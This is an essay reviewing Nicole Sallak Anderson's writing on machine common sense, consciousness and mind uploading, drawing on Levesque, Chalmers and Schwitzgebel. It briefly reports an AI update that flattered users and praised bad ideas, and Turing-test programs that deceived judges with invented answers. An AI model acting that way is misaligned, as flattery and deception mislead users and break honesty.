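# Nicole Sallak Anderson's essays on consciousness, transhumanism and machine minds

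## The author, the institute and the essays that can be traced

Nicole Sallak Anderson is a software engineer turned novelist who lives in California. Since 2013 she has written short essays for general readers about artificial intelligence, the search for a cure for ageing, online privacy and consciousness. She posted them on the blog for her science fiction novel *eHuman Dawn*, and by her own account some of her work also ran at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. The essays are personal and move quickly, and she rarely answers objections in them. One starts at a supermarket checkout, and another at a wedding where a guest asked her when AI would be fully developed. They are interesting because she is an engineer fond of machines who spent years imagining people living inside them and came to doubt that anyone ever would.

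She earned a Bachelor of Science in computer science from Purdue University in 1994 and then developed encryption and network security software, according to *Nicole Sallak Anderson*, a biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. BookLife's later biography, also titled *Nicole Sallak Anderson*, lists her as chief technology officer of a small Silicon Valley startup as well.

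She writes most warmly about a humbler job. In *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?*, a two-part post from January 2014, she recalls her first assignment as a lead engineer, managing the team that fixed faults after the product had reached customers. She calls it every engineer's nightmare and says she loved it. A few months there taught her more about software design than four years of college, because the software kept failing where its designers had not thought about real working conditions. The colleagues she remembers best knew what every component did, what happened when one failed, and how a person would use the product on an ordinary day. Her view that software is only as good as the people who make it came from this job.

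Anderson later left software to raise her two sons. *eHuman Dawn* took her about three years and came out as an e-book in late November 2013 (she gives the 27th in one post and the 26th in another). Its characters are eHumans, human consciousnesses living in manufactured, networked bodies. Barabas (2014), in *Bestseller's World Reviews Nicole Sallak Anderson's eHuman Dawn*, placed the book in the tradition of Orwell and Huxley. Many of the early posts also promote the novel. They often raise a question she had to face while working out the plot, then refer the reader to the book for one possible answer.

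### Four terms

Philosophers mostly use the word "consciousness" to mean subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The philosopher David Chalmers, in Live Science's *The Singularity, Virtual Immortality and the Trouble with Consciousness*, gives the examples of seeing a red rose, hearing a clarinet and smelling mothballs. Each feels a certain way, and a complete map of a brain, down to the particles, would not convey that feeling to someone who had never had the experience. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, with or without experience, so a chess program has some intelligence even if it feels nothing.

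In *Artificial Intelligence is Already Here*, a post from the autumn of 2015, Anderson defines intelligence as the ability "to take input, store it and then act upon it", and consciousness as essentially the ability to see oneself as "I am". The first definition is so broad that a thermostat with a memory would meet it. The second is stricter than the philosophers' definition because it requires a concept of oneself. A hungry baby presumably feels hunger, and so is conscious in Chalmers's sense, but it is not yet conscious by Anderson's definition. An argument about machine consciousness can therefore hold under one of these two definitions of consciousness but not the other.

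Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and death. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes it as a recent set of ideals, or an ideology. Anderson often mentions it alongside "singularity", which usually means a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes very hard to predict. She uses the word loosely, for almost any technology that would join people to machines.

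Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer or an artificial body. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes two routes. Technicians might replace parts of the brain gradually, or scan the brain and load the result into a computer.

### The IEET

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the IEET as a nonprofit in 2004, according to the encyclopedia article *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. The institute calls its outlook "technoprogressive". Its *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) defines this as the belief that technological progress can help human development so long as society makes the technologies safe and distributes them fairly. That condition leaves room for a writer who likes the technology but distrusts the companies that own it, which is roughly Anderson's position. The institute's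 appointees did not have to be transhumanists and held a wide range of views on new technology, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

The IEET also ran a blog on technology and ethics, which carried essays that appeared on other sites. For example, the Lifeboat Foundation published an essay titled *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* (the initials stand for whole brain emulation and artificial general intelligence), about how an explosion of machine intelligence might come about. The IEET and a site named Transhumanity ran it as "Is Price Performance the Wrong Measure for a Coming Intelligence Explosion?" A piece by Anderson could likewise have appeared at the IEET under a different title from the one on her blog.

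It is fairly certain that the IEET published something of hers. In her 2015 Thanksgiving post, *Gratitude—The Secret of Success*, she thanks the readers who know only her blog "or my work posted on IEET". She made the remark in passing to people who could have checked it, and she had little reason to invent it. But she names no title, and no IEET page under her name has turned up, so calling any particular essay below an IEET essay would be a guess.

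### The essays

The Lifeboat Foundation biography lists fifteen articles by Anderson, without dates or places of publication. The text of nine is on her blog, but only the titles of the other six are available. The biography must date from before early 2015, because it gives that as the expected date of the sequel to *eHuman Dawn*. The list runs from newest to oldest wherever its order can be checked against the blog, so its first seven titles probably date from the year after January 2014. The table also includes ten blog posts that are not on the list, but no IEET entries, for the reason just given.

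| Title | Date | Where it appears | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Somebody's Watching Me* | Autumn 2013 | Blog | Online privacy |
| *Google Takes On Death* | Autumn 2013 | Blog | Google's venture into ageing research |
| *In Defense of the Senses* | Autumn 2013 | Blog | Life without a biological body |
| *The Web of Life* | Autumn 2013 | Blog, Lifeboat list | Interdependence in nature and online |
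| *Celebrating the Holidays...Forever* | Late 2013 | Blog, Lifeboat list | Holidays among people who never die |
| *Which Side Are You On?* | December 2013 | Blog, Lifeboat list | State surveillance |
| *It's The Question That Drives Us* | December 2013 | Blog, Lifeboat list | Schooling in the age of search engines |
| *Sex in the eHuman City* | Winter 2013–14 | Blog, Lifeboat list | Love and birth in a world without death |
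| *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?* | January 2014 | Blog, Lifeboat list | AI and the people who design it |
| *Minding the Geek Gap* | January 2014 | Blog, Lifeboat list | Learning to program |
| *Book Review: The Atlantis Gene and The Atlantis Plague* | January 2014 | Blog, Lifeboat list | Two thrillers by A.G. Riddle |
| *Protecting the Cultural Commons* | Probably 2014; posted June 2016 | Blog, Lifeboat list (title varies) | Net neutrality |
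| *Hey Humans--Robots Are NOT Better Than You!* | Autumn 2015 | Blog | Human purpose once robots take the jobs |
| *Artificial Intelligence is Already Here* | Autumn 2015 | Blog | Intelligence and consciousness |
| *Gratitude—The Secret of Success* | November 2015 | Blog | Thanks to family and readers |
| *Hacktivism* | November 2015 | Blog | Hackers against Islamic State |
| *YouTube Will Save Civilization* | Late 2015 | Blog | Practical skills |
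| *Forget Self-Aware Machines* | February 2017 | Blog | Human self-awareness and propaganda |
| *Amusing Ourselves Beyond Death* | February 2017 | Blog | Entertainment, the body and uploading |
| *Where My Demons Hide* | Probably 2014 | Lifeboat list only | Unknown |
| *Dancing With Myself: Can Humans Truly Fall in Love with an Operating System?* | Probably 2014 | Lifeboat list only | As in the subtitle |
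| *It's Not My Fault: The Reality of Group Evil* | Probably 2014 | Lifeboat list only | As in the subtitle |
| *I'm a Believer* | Probably 2014 | Lifeboat list only | Unknown |
| *Book Review: The Transhumanist Wager* | Probably 2014 | Lifeboat list only | Zoltan Istvan's novel |
| *One Nation, Left Behind* | Probably 2014 | Lifeboat list only | Unknown |

The January 2014 post on common sense refers to another title on her blog, "Can Google Stop Death?", which is almost certainly *Google Takes On Death* under another name.

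Many of these posts are about who owns the network and have little to do with machine minds. *Somebody's Watching Me* was written while Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA) were in the news. Anderson begins with an inconsistency she finds funny, that people post family birthdays on Facebook and then resent strangers for looking. Her explanation is that investors spent billions on the internet and want a return, so the user of a free service is a data set rather than a customer. She says people can still choose what they reveal, but she expects that protection to disappear once the devices move inside the body.

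*Google Takes On Death* applies the same reasoning to Calico, the company Google set up to work on ageing. If the cure were an implant that adjusted its own doses and reported to a network, customers could not leave the provider without removing what kept them young. Anderson presents this as a guess, and nobody had built such an implant. But any life-extending treatment that depends on a continuing service would give its supplier much the same hold over customers.

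By December 2013 she had a name for what she thought was at stake. *Which Side Are You On?* followed reports that the NSA had infiltrated online games such as World of Warcraft. Eight technology companies and more than 500 authors had protested against state surveillance that week, and she welcomed the alliance while noting that the companies were worried about their profits. Surveillance, she wrote, trespasses on "the cultural commons of our humanity". In *Protecting the Cultural Commons* (2016) she develops the phrase into a comparison with public land. Theodore Roosevelt protected some 230 million acres as president, and she asks Barack Obama to do the same for bandwidth by defending net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all traffic alike. (The appeal reads as if Obama's government had yet to act. US regulators adopted strong net neutrality rules in February 2015,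 which is another reason to think she wrote the text well before she posted it in June 2016.)

The comparison doesn't quite work. Roosevelt could largely reserve land that the federal government already held, but the internet's cables and servers belong mostly to companies, which paid to build them, as she had pointed out in a 2013 post. Net neutrality regulates these companies but leaves the networks in private hands. She could have argued that some private networks matter so much that the public should set terms for their use, but she doesn't make that argument.

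Anderson writes fairly favourably about hackers in these posts. *The Web of Life* likens internet whistleblowers to canaries in a coal mine, whose fate warns everyone else. In *Hacktivism* she remembers her father, an electrical engineer, building army communications towers in Vietnam under daily fire, which the enemy destroyed every night. She compares this with the group Anonymous, which was flooding pro-Islamic State hashtags with Rick Astley videos, and prefers the newer method of disrupting an enemy's communications. That method is plainly safer for the people using it, but the press reports she quotes describe the pranks and don't include evidence of whether recruitment fell.

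Education is her other steady interest. In *It's The Question That Drives Us* she argues that search engines have made memorised answers less valuable, and that schools should teach children which questions to ask. She partly concedes that asking a good question takes some knowledge when she says a child still needs to know the rough order of historical events. *YouTube Will Save Civilization* praises the amateurs whose videos teach the household skills that schools have dropped. Her husband had just used one of these videos to repair their gas fireplace.

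*Minding the Geek Gap* urges everyone over about twelve to learn to program. Anderson cites a forecast of 1.4 million new US software jobs between 2012 and 2022, with American graduates on course to fill only 30 per cent of them. She also cites a 2010 unemployment rate of 3.8 per cent in software and engineering, compared with 9.6 per cent overall. These figures make a decent case for learning to code in 2014, but they can't support her promise that a programmer will "always have a job". Her main reason, ahead of pay and vacancies, is that she thinks the people who write the code will shape the networked society she sees coming, and she wants humanists among them.

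Her later essays are harder to trace. BookLife credits her with five books and with pieces on subjects from "AI and Zen" to tiny houses, direct democracy and the loneliness of modern parenting. The parenting piece was a top-twenty story on the publishing site Medium. "AI and Zen" sounds closest to the earlier posts in subject, but neither its text nor its date has turned up.

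## Whether machines can have common sense or consciousness

Anderson discusses machine intelligence most fully in *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?*, the January 2014 post in which she also recalls her maintenance job. She had been thinking about the subject because of *Her*, a film released the month before about a man who falls in love with an operating system, and the trailer for *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp predicts a mind greater than all the minds that have ever lived. Two readers then sent her articles about AI, and she based each half of the post on one of the articles.

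Anderson asks whether a machine could foresee complex patterns, sense that something is wrong, and choose by instinct and past experience. She says she doesn't mean speed or memory. AI researchers usually mean much less by common sense. Yejin Choi, a researcher at the University of Washington, defined it in the Axios interview *Yejin Choi* (2018) as "fairly trivial everyday knowledge" about people and the world. Nearly everyone has that knowledge, but Anderson is describing something closer to good judgement, which she thinks many scientists lack.

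### The makers and their blind spots

Anderson's recurring premise is that software is only as good as the people who make it. If so, the best guide to future AI is the record of the people likely to build it. She is critical of the last forty years of applied science, and blames the "scientific mind" for clearing rainforest at an unsustainable rate to raise cattle for fast-food chains. She also suggests that the products agricultural companies developed to kill insects and weeds may have set off the collapse of honey bee colonies, even though crops need bees for pollination. She expects people who failed to see how living things depend on one another to build the same blindness into AI. If machines do turn on us, as they do in many films, she thinks it will be because AI "will mimic what its creators believe".

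In January she used this idea as a warning, but she had used it more cheerfully a few months earlier. In *The Web of Life*, she defended the internet against people who call it evil by writing that our technology is "as good, and as bad, as we are".

Anderson's two examples don't support the premise very well. Ranchers and food companies clear rainforest because beef is profitable, and most of them know the trees will be gone. The problem there was the incentive, which more far-sighted engineers would not have changed. The bees are a better example, since nobody set out to kill pollinators. But researchers have mostly blamed a mixture of mites, disease, poor forage and pesticides for the losses, so the scientific mindset is at most one cause among several. Scientists were also the ones who noticed the damage and worked out its causes. Anderson partly recognizes the problem with incentives,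 because her remedy includes a business community that stops caring only about profits.

The rest of Anderson's remedy is for companies to hire the engineers with the most common sense and for the scientists involved to care about humanity and the planet as a whole. She wants the best people to take part, "Not just the smartest."

### Shatterpoints and curry

The second half of the post is more persuasive because Anderson is writing about work she did herself. She compares the engineers she admired on the maintenance team to Mace Windu, the Jedi in *Star Wars* who can see "shatterpoints", places where several events meet and could break a whole system. She says nobody can predict every failure, but these engineers wrote the most resilient code and could repair it on the spot when something broke.

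Her example of a missed shatterpoint is a medical implant that monitors tiny robots in a patient's bloodstream. Nobody included curry in the requirements, so when the patient eats Indian food for the first time, the implant doesn't recognise curry's effect on glucose levels and gets stuck. The engineers followed their instructions exactly, but they hadn't considered what the patient might eat.

The implant example is a good one, and real software often fails this way. But it assumes that engineers write down in advance what the machine should do, as they did at Anderson's old company. The developers of today's leading AI systems write comparatively few such rules. They train a model on a very large body of examples, and it picks up patterns that nobody specified. A trained implant could still fail on curry, but probably because too few of the patients in its training data ate any. A thoughtful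 engineer might notice that gap, but a less thoughtful one with a good checklist might too.

Her job also suggests a remedy that she doesn't discuss. The maintenance team existed because customers found and reported faults that the designers had missed, and got them repaired. This process improves software whether or not the original designers were wise. But it depends on people being able to survive the faults and report them, which is reasonable to assume for network software but not for an implant.

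### Levesque's alligator

The second half draws on a *New Yorker* article by the psychologist Gary Marcus about Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Levesque thought the Turing test was far too easy to game. A machine passes the test if a person exchanging typed messages with it takes it for a human. If the judge asks "How tall are you?", the machine has to make up a height to pass. The programs that did best in the annual contests deceived judges with bluster and changes of subject.

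Levesque preferred questions that nobody had asked before but any adult could answer, such as whether an alligator can run the hundred-metre hurdles. A person pictures the alligator's legs and the hurdles and says no. According to Marcus, a Google search returned pages about the Florida Gators, a university athletics team.

Anderson connects this with her own complaint about engineers. A program tuned to beat a test, like one written to satisfy a requirements document, can meet its target and be useless outside it. This is the best idea in the post. She then suggests, more strangely, that we may need to teach AI "to solve rational problems with an irrational mind", by which she means linking possibilities that seem unrelated. But the alligator question can be answered by combining two ordinary facts, without irrational thinking.

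For some years Levesque's scepticism looked justified. In 2018 Axios still described machine common sense as a problem that researchers had failed to solve for decades, and reported that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was putting another 125 million dollars into his AI institute to try again. By then Levesque had turned his idea into a formal test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical item says that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big. If "big" is replaced with "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, so the reader has to know how objects fit into containers.

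*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Kocijan, Marcus and colleagues, recounts how programs passed 90 per cent on these items by 2019. The winning systems were language models that their developers had trained first on huge quantities of text and then on problems of this type. Levesque could fairly have objected that this was again tuning software to a test. That objection has less force against current chatbots, which can answer the alligator question and many variations on it without special preparation, though the original question is now too well known to test anything.

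Anderson wrote that "Computers can have common sense, if their creators have common sense", and by creators she meant a team of engineers. The models succeeded by learning everyday knowledge from text that millions of people had written for other reasons, not from their engineers. Her line that AI "can only become what we are" therefore holds up better if "we" means everyone who writes rather than the staff of a software company. This also makes her remedy harder to carry out, because nobody can select all those writers for their good judgement.

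### Can software be better than its makers?

Her premise can be a claim about ability or a claim about values, and Anderson moves between the two without saying so.

She states the first directly when she writes that computers are "only as intelligent as the engineers who program them". This was already false in 2014. None of the engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue could have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, but in 1997 their program did. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. None of its developers could have matched him. AlphaGo had learned much of its skill by playing against itself rather than from its engineers. One of its moves in the second game looked so strange that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win that game.

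Anderson could fairly reply that winning a board game isn't common sense as she uses the term, since a program can beat a champion and still be unable to predict what will happen when people start using it. But then she needs a separate reason to think that a program's foresight, unlike its skill at Go, can't exceed its makers', and the post doesn't give one.

The claim about values is stronger. Developers choose the training data, which behaviour to reward and what to sell, and their priorities can enter the product at each point. In Anderson's novel the makers have almost total control, and the danger comes from machines that do exactly what their owners want. She opens the post with a passage from the novel in which a character explains that a small app could wipe an eHuman's last few days of memory, and that eHuman software is very easy to manipulate.

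Real developers have less control than that. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and praised even plainly bad ideas. OpenAI had not intended this and withdrew the update within days. It later said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users, who tend to approve of answers that please them. Perhaps models reflect what their developers rewarded, whatever they meant to reward, but that is a different claim from Anderson's. It means that conscientious people can build a system with a fault they would never accept in a colleague, so choosing good makers isn't enough without a great deal of testing.

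Three years after the common-sense post, Anderson shifted some of the blame from the makers to the users. In *Forget Self-Aware Machines—We Need Self-Aware Humans* (2017), she argues that AI is already dangerous because clever people can use it to manipulate everyone else. Her main example is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that built psychological profiles of voters, which she holds responsible for both Brexit and the election of Donald Trump. She took this claim from a single article, and it is greatly overstated. The British data regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had played no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. Her general point still holds, since people can use a persuasive machine to do harm whatever its designers believed.

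### Intelligence without consciousness

Anderson's common-sense post takes no position on whether a machine could be conscious. In the first half, she asks "What is intelligence without consciousness?" among a run of other questions, but she never returns to it. The rest of her argument doesn't depend on the answer, because neither an implant that copes with curry nor an AI that picks up its makers' contempt for nature has to feel anything.

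The untraced "Dancing With Myself" sounds like a response to *Her*. Its subtitle is about whether humans can fall in love with an operating system, which is a question about the human's feelings and doesn't indicate a position on whether machines can have common sense or consciousness.

A few remarks in her other posts come closer. In *Which Side Are You On?* she says that human intelligence differs from artificial intelligence because computers work in binary and people don't think in either/or. This confuses the code with what the code can express. A digital photograph is stored as ones and zeros but can show millions of colours, and a program can record that something is 63 per cent likely. She adds that human decisions are "more quantum", meaning that nobody can tell what a person will do next, but this is also true of a program that uses a random number generator.

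*The Web of Life* reports that researchers, whom Anderson doesn't name, are beginning to think that consciousness has no central seat and exists in every cell of the body. She then says that the internet works in the same way, with data moving between millions of devices and no centre, and that it has "a life of its own". Locating consciousness in cells would seem to rule out a conscious computer, which has none. But if spreading information through a network were enough for consciousness, the internet would be a candidate. Anderson doesn't notice that her comparison can support either conclusion.

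By 2017 she was writing that AI is "not yet self-aware", which leaves open the possibility that it could become so. In that post, she uses self-awareness mostly to mean the capacity to stop and reflect. A hurricane can't consider what it is doing, a toddler barely can, and an adult can. She calls human consciousness a "failsafe" that nature has given us against our own power. Her point is about responsibility, and a machine might check its own actions in this way without having any experiences.

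### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

Levesque's complaint about the Turing test applies even more strongly to consciousness. A machine that has learned from human writing will talk about pain and boredom because people do. If asked whether it is sad, it may say yes for the same reason the contest programs gave a height.

The Noahpinion blog post *The moderately easy problem of consciousness* argues that the Turing test measures intelligence, and that a system could pass it without feeling anything. Its evidence is that people can already pass other species' versions of the test by building machines that animals take for their own kind, though neither the machine nor its builder shares the animal's experience. A decoy does fool a duck, but a duck is easy to fool and looks only briefly. The comparison therefore shows that some imitation is possible without experience, but leaves open whether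 a much deeper imitation would be.

Schwitzgebel (2026), a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks nobody knows whether machines can be conscious, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness people dispute. His *AI and Consciousness* argues mainly against anyone who finds the answer obvious. Many prominent people take machine consciousness seriously. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is the leading advocate of global workspace theory, which holds that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised systems. In 2017 he and two colleagues argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. In 2023 David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI,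 said in 2025 that conscious AI already exists.

On the other side, Schwitzgebel lists the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the philosophers Ned Block, Peter Godfrey-Smith and John Searle, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. They think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. He also cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. The survey is good evidence that the idea isn't fringe, but it provides little evidence about whether the idea is true, because building a language model gives a person no special knowledge of what experience is.

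Schwitzgebel expects the uncertainty to last because, he argues, introspection and the analysis of concepts can't tell us which features are essential to consciousness, and science won't do so in the near future. He lists ten features that might be essential. One is unity, which means that the sights and sounds of a given moment belong to a single experience. Another is access, which means that a conscious experience is always available for reasoning, memory or speech. If unity is essential, a disunified system can't be conscious, and this might rule out a chatbot holding thousands of separate conversations at once. If unity isn't essential, the separate conversations don't help us decide whether the chatbot is conscious.

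Anderson defines consciousness as the ability to see oneself as "I am." This is quite close to subjectivity, one of the ten possibly essential features of consciousness that Schwitzgebel lists, which he describes as having a sense of oneself as the one having an experience. Anderson treats it as settled that consciousness requires this sense of self, while Schwitzgebel thinks a reasonable person could doubt it.

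Sceptics also offer an account of what consciousness requires. Seth argues that only living things are candidates for it. His essay "The Mythology Of Conscious AI" won the 2025 Berggruen prize for an essay in English, and Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, presents it as a challenge to the idea that complex computation can give rise to consciousness. Anderson's *The Web of Life* would have led to roughly the same view if she had written only about cells and left out the internet. If Seth is right, no gain in machine intelligence, however large, is progress towards machine experience.

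For much of the twentieth century, many scientists thought it suspect even to talk about consciousness, according to *Artificial consciousness* (Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, 2026). For much longer, people credited only some humans with a soul. Now some researchers treat artificial consciousness as a goal. Anderson objected to this goal in 2017, asking why we should put so much effort into making machines self-aware before we had become self-aware ourselves.

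The economist Yanis Varoufakis raises an objection closer to her posts about who owns the network. In *AI and the false consciousness trap*, Varoufakis (2026) argues that people who casually accept that chatbots are conscious strengthen the hold of the companies that own them. He may be right about the effect, and Schwitzgebel also worries that people could sacrifice real human interests for machines that feel nothing. But who gains from a belief doesn't show whether it is true. A company that rents out an AI system also gains if everyone agrees that the system can't suffer, because then nobody will ask how hard the company works it.

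## Mind uploading, human identity and the spiritual side of transhumanism

Anderson thinks about uploading mostly through her own novel. *eHuman Dawn* takes place in 2242, in a world without disease, war or famine, where nobody dies or is born. People live in bodies of metal, plastic and fibre optics, connected to a network operating system called Neuro. The hero, a journalist named Adam Winter, has lived in such a body for nearly two hundred years. He has to recharge it from the network, and he discovers that the World Government is cutting power to whole cities and that his own is on the list. In the interview *Nicole Sallak Anderson, author of eHuman Dawn* (2014), Anderson explains that the idea came from a dream in which she was living in an android body while the government shut down the grid to flush out terrorists.

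Neuro also reaches into people's heads. Santa Cruz News (2013) describes a world in which the network's software produces and controls memories and thoughts.

In *Can You Teach a Computer Common Sense?* Anderson quotes an attack on Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that people will merge with machines and live forever. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote that Kurzweil "believes in and longs for the death of mankind", because the world he predicts would contain life but no human life. Gelernter compares Kurzweil's immortal to someone with steel skin, a nuclear reactor for a stomach and an IQ of 10,000, and says we have no idea what such a being would be.

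In a "true confession," Anderson says she had the same thought "over and over again" while writing, and she doesn't defend Kurzweil. She wants Adam and Dawn, the first eHuman, to be human, but she isn't sure what they are. Her own reason for doubt is that eHumans have human needs and desires, but the scientists who created them control those desires completely. She asks, "Is that a real human existence?"

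Anderson worries about who decides what a man wants, whereas Gelernter worries about what the man is made of and how clever he is. A man made of steel would trouble Gelernter even if he ran his own mind, while Anderson would be troubled by an implant that rewrote an otherwise ordinary man's wishes.

Gelernter's version is weaker. Steel skin shouldn't matter much, since nobody doubts the humanity of people with artificial hips. The IQ of 10,000 is harder to dismiss, but even if such a man isn't human, it doesn't follow that anyone has died. An animal stops being a caterpillar when it becomes a butterfly, but it survives the change.

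It helps to separate four questions about an upload: whether it is conscious, whether it is the same person as before, whether it is human, and whether it is free. Anderson asks whether eHumans are human and whether they are free, usually together. She assumes they are conscious. In *In Defense of the Senses* she tells readers to picture Data, the android from *Star Trek*, but "with an actual human consciousness operating it". Whether the person survives uploading matters to the plot of the novel but hardly comes up in the essays. She comes close to the question in *Google Takes On Death*, when she reads that Google hopes to let us live forever as ourselves and asks, "What might that self look like?" She answers that it will have to be attractive, because no one wants to live forever in an old body.

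### Chalmers on consciousness

Chalmers addresses the two questions that Anderson mostly skips. He describes three kinds of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, cut it into layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and replaces it, and this repeats until no original neurons are left. Non-destructive uploading would collect the same detail from a living brain without damaging it, perhaps with a high-resolution scanner, though no such scanner was expected soon when he wrote.

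If consciousness requires biology, no upload is conscious. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends instead on how a system's parts affect one another, and he uses gradual uploading to argue for this. If each replacement part does exactly what the old neuron did, the patient behaves just as before and still says she is conscious. Her experience could vanish suddenly, fade, or stay.

If her experience vanished suddenly as her neurons were replaced, a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, she might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours, with nothing wrong in her reasoning. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a mind in good working order could be so mistaken about itself. He concludes that her experience most plausibly stays throughout, even after the last neuron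 has gone.

The argument is good, but it depends on how odd the fading case is. Some people who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers could answer that their brains are malfunctioning, whereas his patient's brain does everything it did before. He also assumes that a computer can reproduce a neuron's behaviour in full, which he admits is a substantial claim.

Trying the procedure wouldn't settle the matter. In *Transhumanism, Ethics, and the Internet*, a report from February 2014, the ethicist Brian Green asks how much of a brain surgeons could replace before the prosthesis is your brain, and he expects experiments to provide the answer. But Chalmers's patient talks and acts normally in all three cases, so we couldn't tell which one had occurred by watching her. Chalmers predicts that most people would be convinced anyway once their friends and relatives had been through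 the procedure. He is probably right, but they would be just as convinced if it had failed.

### Chalmers on survival

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Suppose technicians scan Dave without harming him and switch on the copy. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this reasoning, destructive uploading kills the original person and leaves only a close copy.

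Chalmers also argues for the opposite conclusion, that a person survives destructive uploading. He imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a perfect substitute every month for 100 months, and calls the person after *n* months Dave*n*. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain this way surely doesn't end a life, so each Dave*n*+1 is the same person as Dave*n*. If a is b and b is c, then a is c, so Dave100 is Dave. The same process could take hours, minutes or seconds. There is no obvious speed at which Dave stops surviving, and the limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

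These arguments can't both be sound. Someone who thinks Dave survives can borrow an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit and say that after a non-destructive scan, Dave survives as both beings in the sense that matters, though neither is strictly identical to him. Someone who thinks he dies can say that the intermediate stages matter, because a ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces one plank at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Survival may also come in degrees, so that Dave gradually ceases to exist, like a heap of sand losing grains. Chalmers replies that our brains replace their matter anyway, so on that view we might have to say that ordinary life is slowly killing us.

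Chalmers leans towards survival but says he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading, and would choose it if it were available. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent believed or leaned towards believing that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, and 31 per cent thought it would be death. When he and David Bourget ran the survey again in 2020, they asked about uploading directly, and about 54 per cent said it would be death and 27 per cent said it would be survival.

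The novel avoids the copying problem, which is that if Adam is software, the World Government could run two copies of him. Barabas writes that scientists learned to store a person's "life essence" in a manufactured body, which sounds like one thing moving from place to place.

The question of survival does arise in the novel in another form. Unhappy eHumans can "Jump" into a new body and start a new life, but they lose all memory of the old one. Adam has never Jumped. He regards it as death because he thinks true immortality lies in memory. His view is close to what Chalmers calls a psychological theory, in which a person survives through connected memories and other mental states. Yet Barabas reports that Adam has to find out who he was before humanity moved into eHuman bodies. If he has lost his memories of that time, then by his own standard the man who entered the body two centuries ago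 is dead.

Adam could relax the standard a little. Nobody remembers being two years old, but we don't think the toddler died, because each year's memories overlap with the next. A Jump breaks that continuity all at once.

### Who controls the upload

Anderson's worry about control would remain even if gradual uploading worked and Adam were conscious and still the same man, because Chalmers's arguments don't depend on who can access and change the upload. If anything, success would make the problem worse, since the technology's owner can reach more of a person the more completely that person is preserved.

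Cutting Adam's power is the crudest way to control him. The threat of it could coerce him, but his wishes would still be his own, as they are for people who depend on a ventilator. Changing what he wants is more serious, because afterwards he would see no reason to object. In *Somebody's Watching Me*, Anderson imagines companies using small suggestions, like those of autocorrect, to make people want their products. She asks how we could know whether anything we thought on the network "was truly ours".

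One could object that nobody chooses their desires. We inherit hunger, and we pick up many of our other desires from parents, friends and advertisers. If desires had to start with us to be ours, nobody would ever have had a real human existence. Anderson could reply that a grown child can reexamine what her parents taught her and reject it, whereas the owners of Neuro can keep adjusting an eHuman indefinitely and can remove its urge to reexamine its desires.

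She overstates the case when she says that the scientists control eHuman desires completely. Santa Cruz News describes the Resistance as eHumans who no longer want the network to control their thoughts and desires, a wish that the scientists evidently failed to prevent. The Resistance also wants to take over Neuro, so its members seem to object more to Neuro's owners than to Neuro itself.

That suggests her worry could be answered by changing the owners or the law. An eHuman could have his own power source, software that nobody may alter without his consent, and the right to move to another network. Anderson is open to this. In *Which Side Are You On?* she explains that in her novel, big business sold the eHuman body to the world for profit, and government went along because a networked population is easy to control. But she ends the post hoping that writers and technology companies can together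 win "solid protection laws" that would make such a future safer.

Different laws would help, and since such laws are possible, a manufactured body needn't make a life unfree. But consent is a poor safeguard for a person whose willingness to consent can be edited. Somebody independent would have to keep records of what he was like before each change.

The protection also has to last. Anderson asks whether the owners of the technology will use it for good, and adds, "Forever?" If the safeguards had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure during Adam's two hundred years would be about 87 per cent. People with ordinary lifespans also live under bad governments, but they remain free to hate those governments privately.

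### Bodies and death

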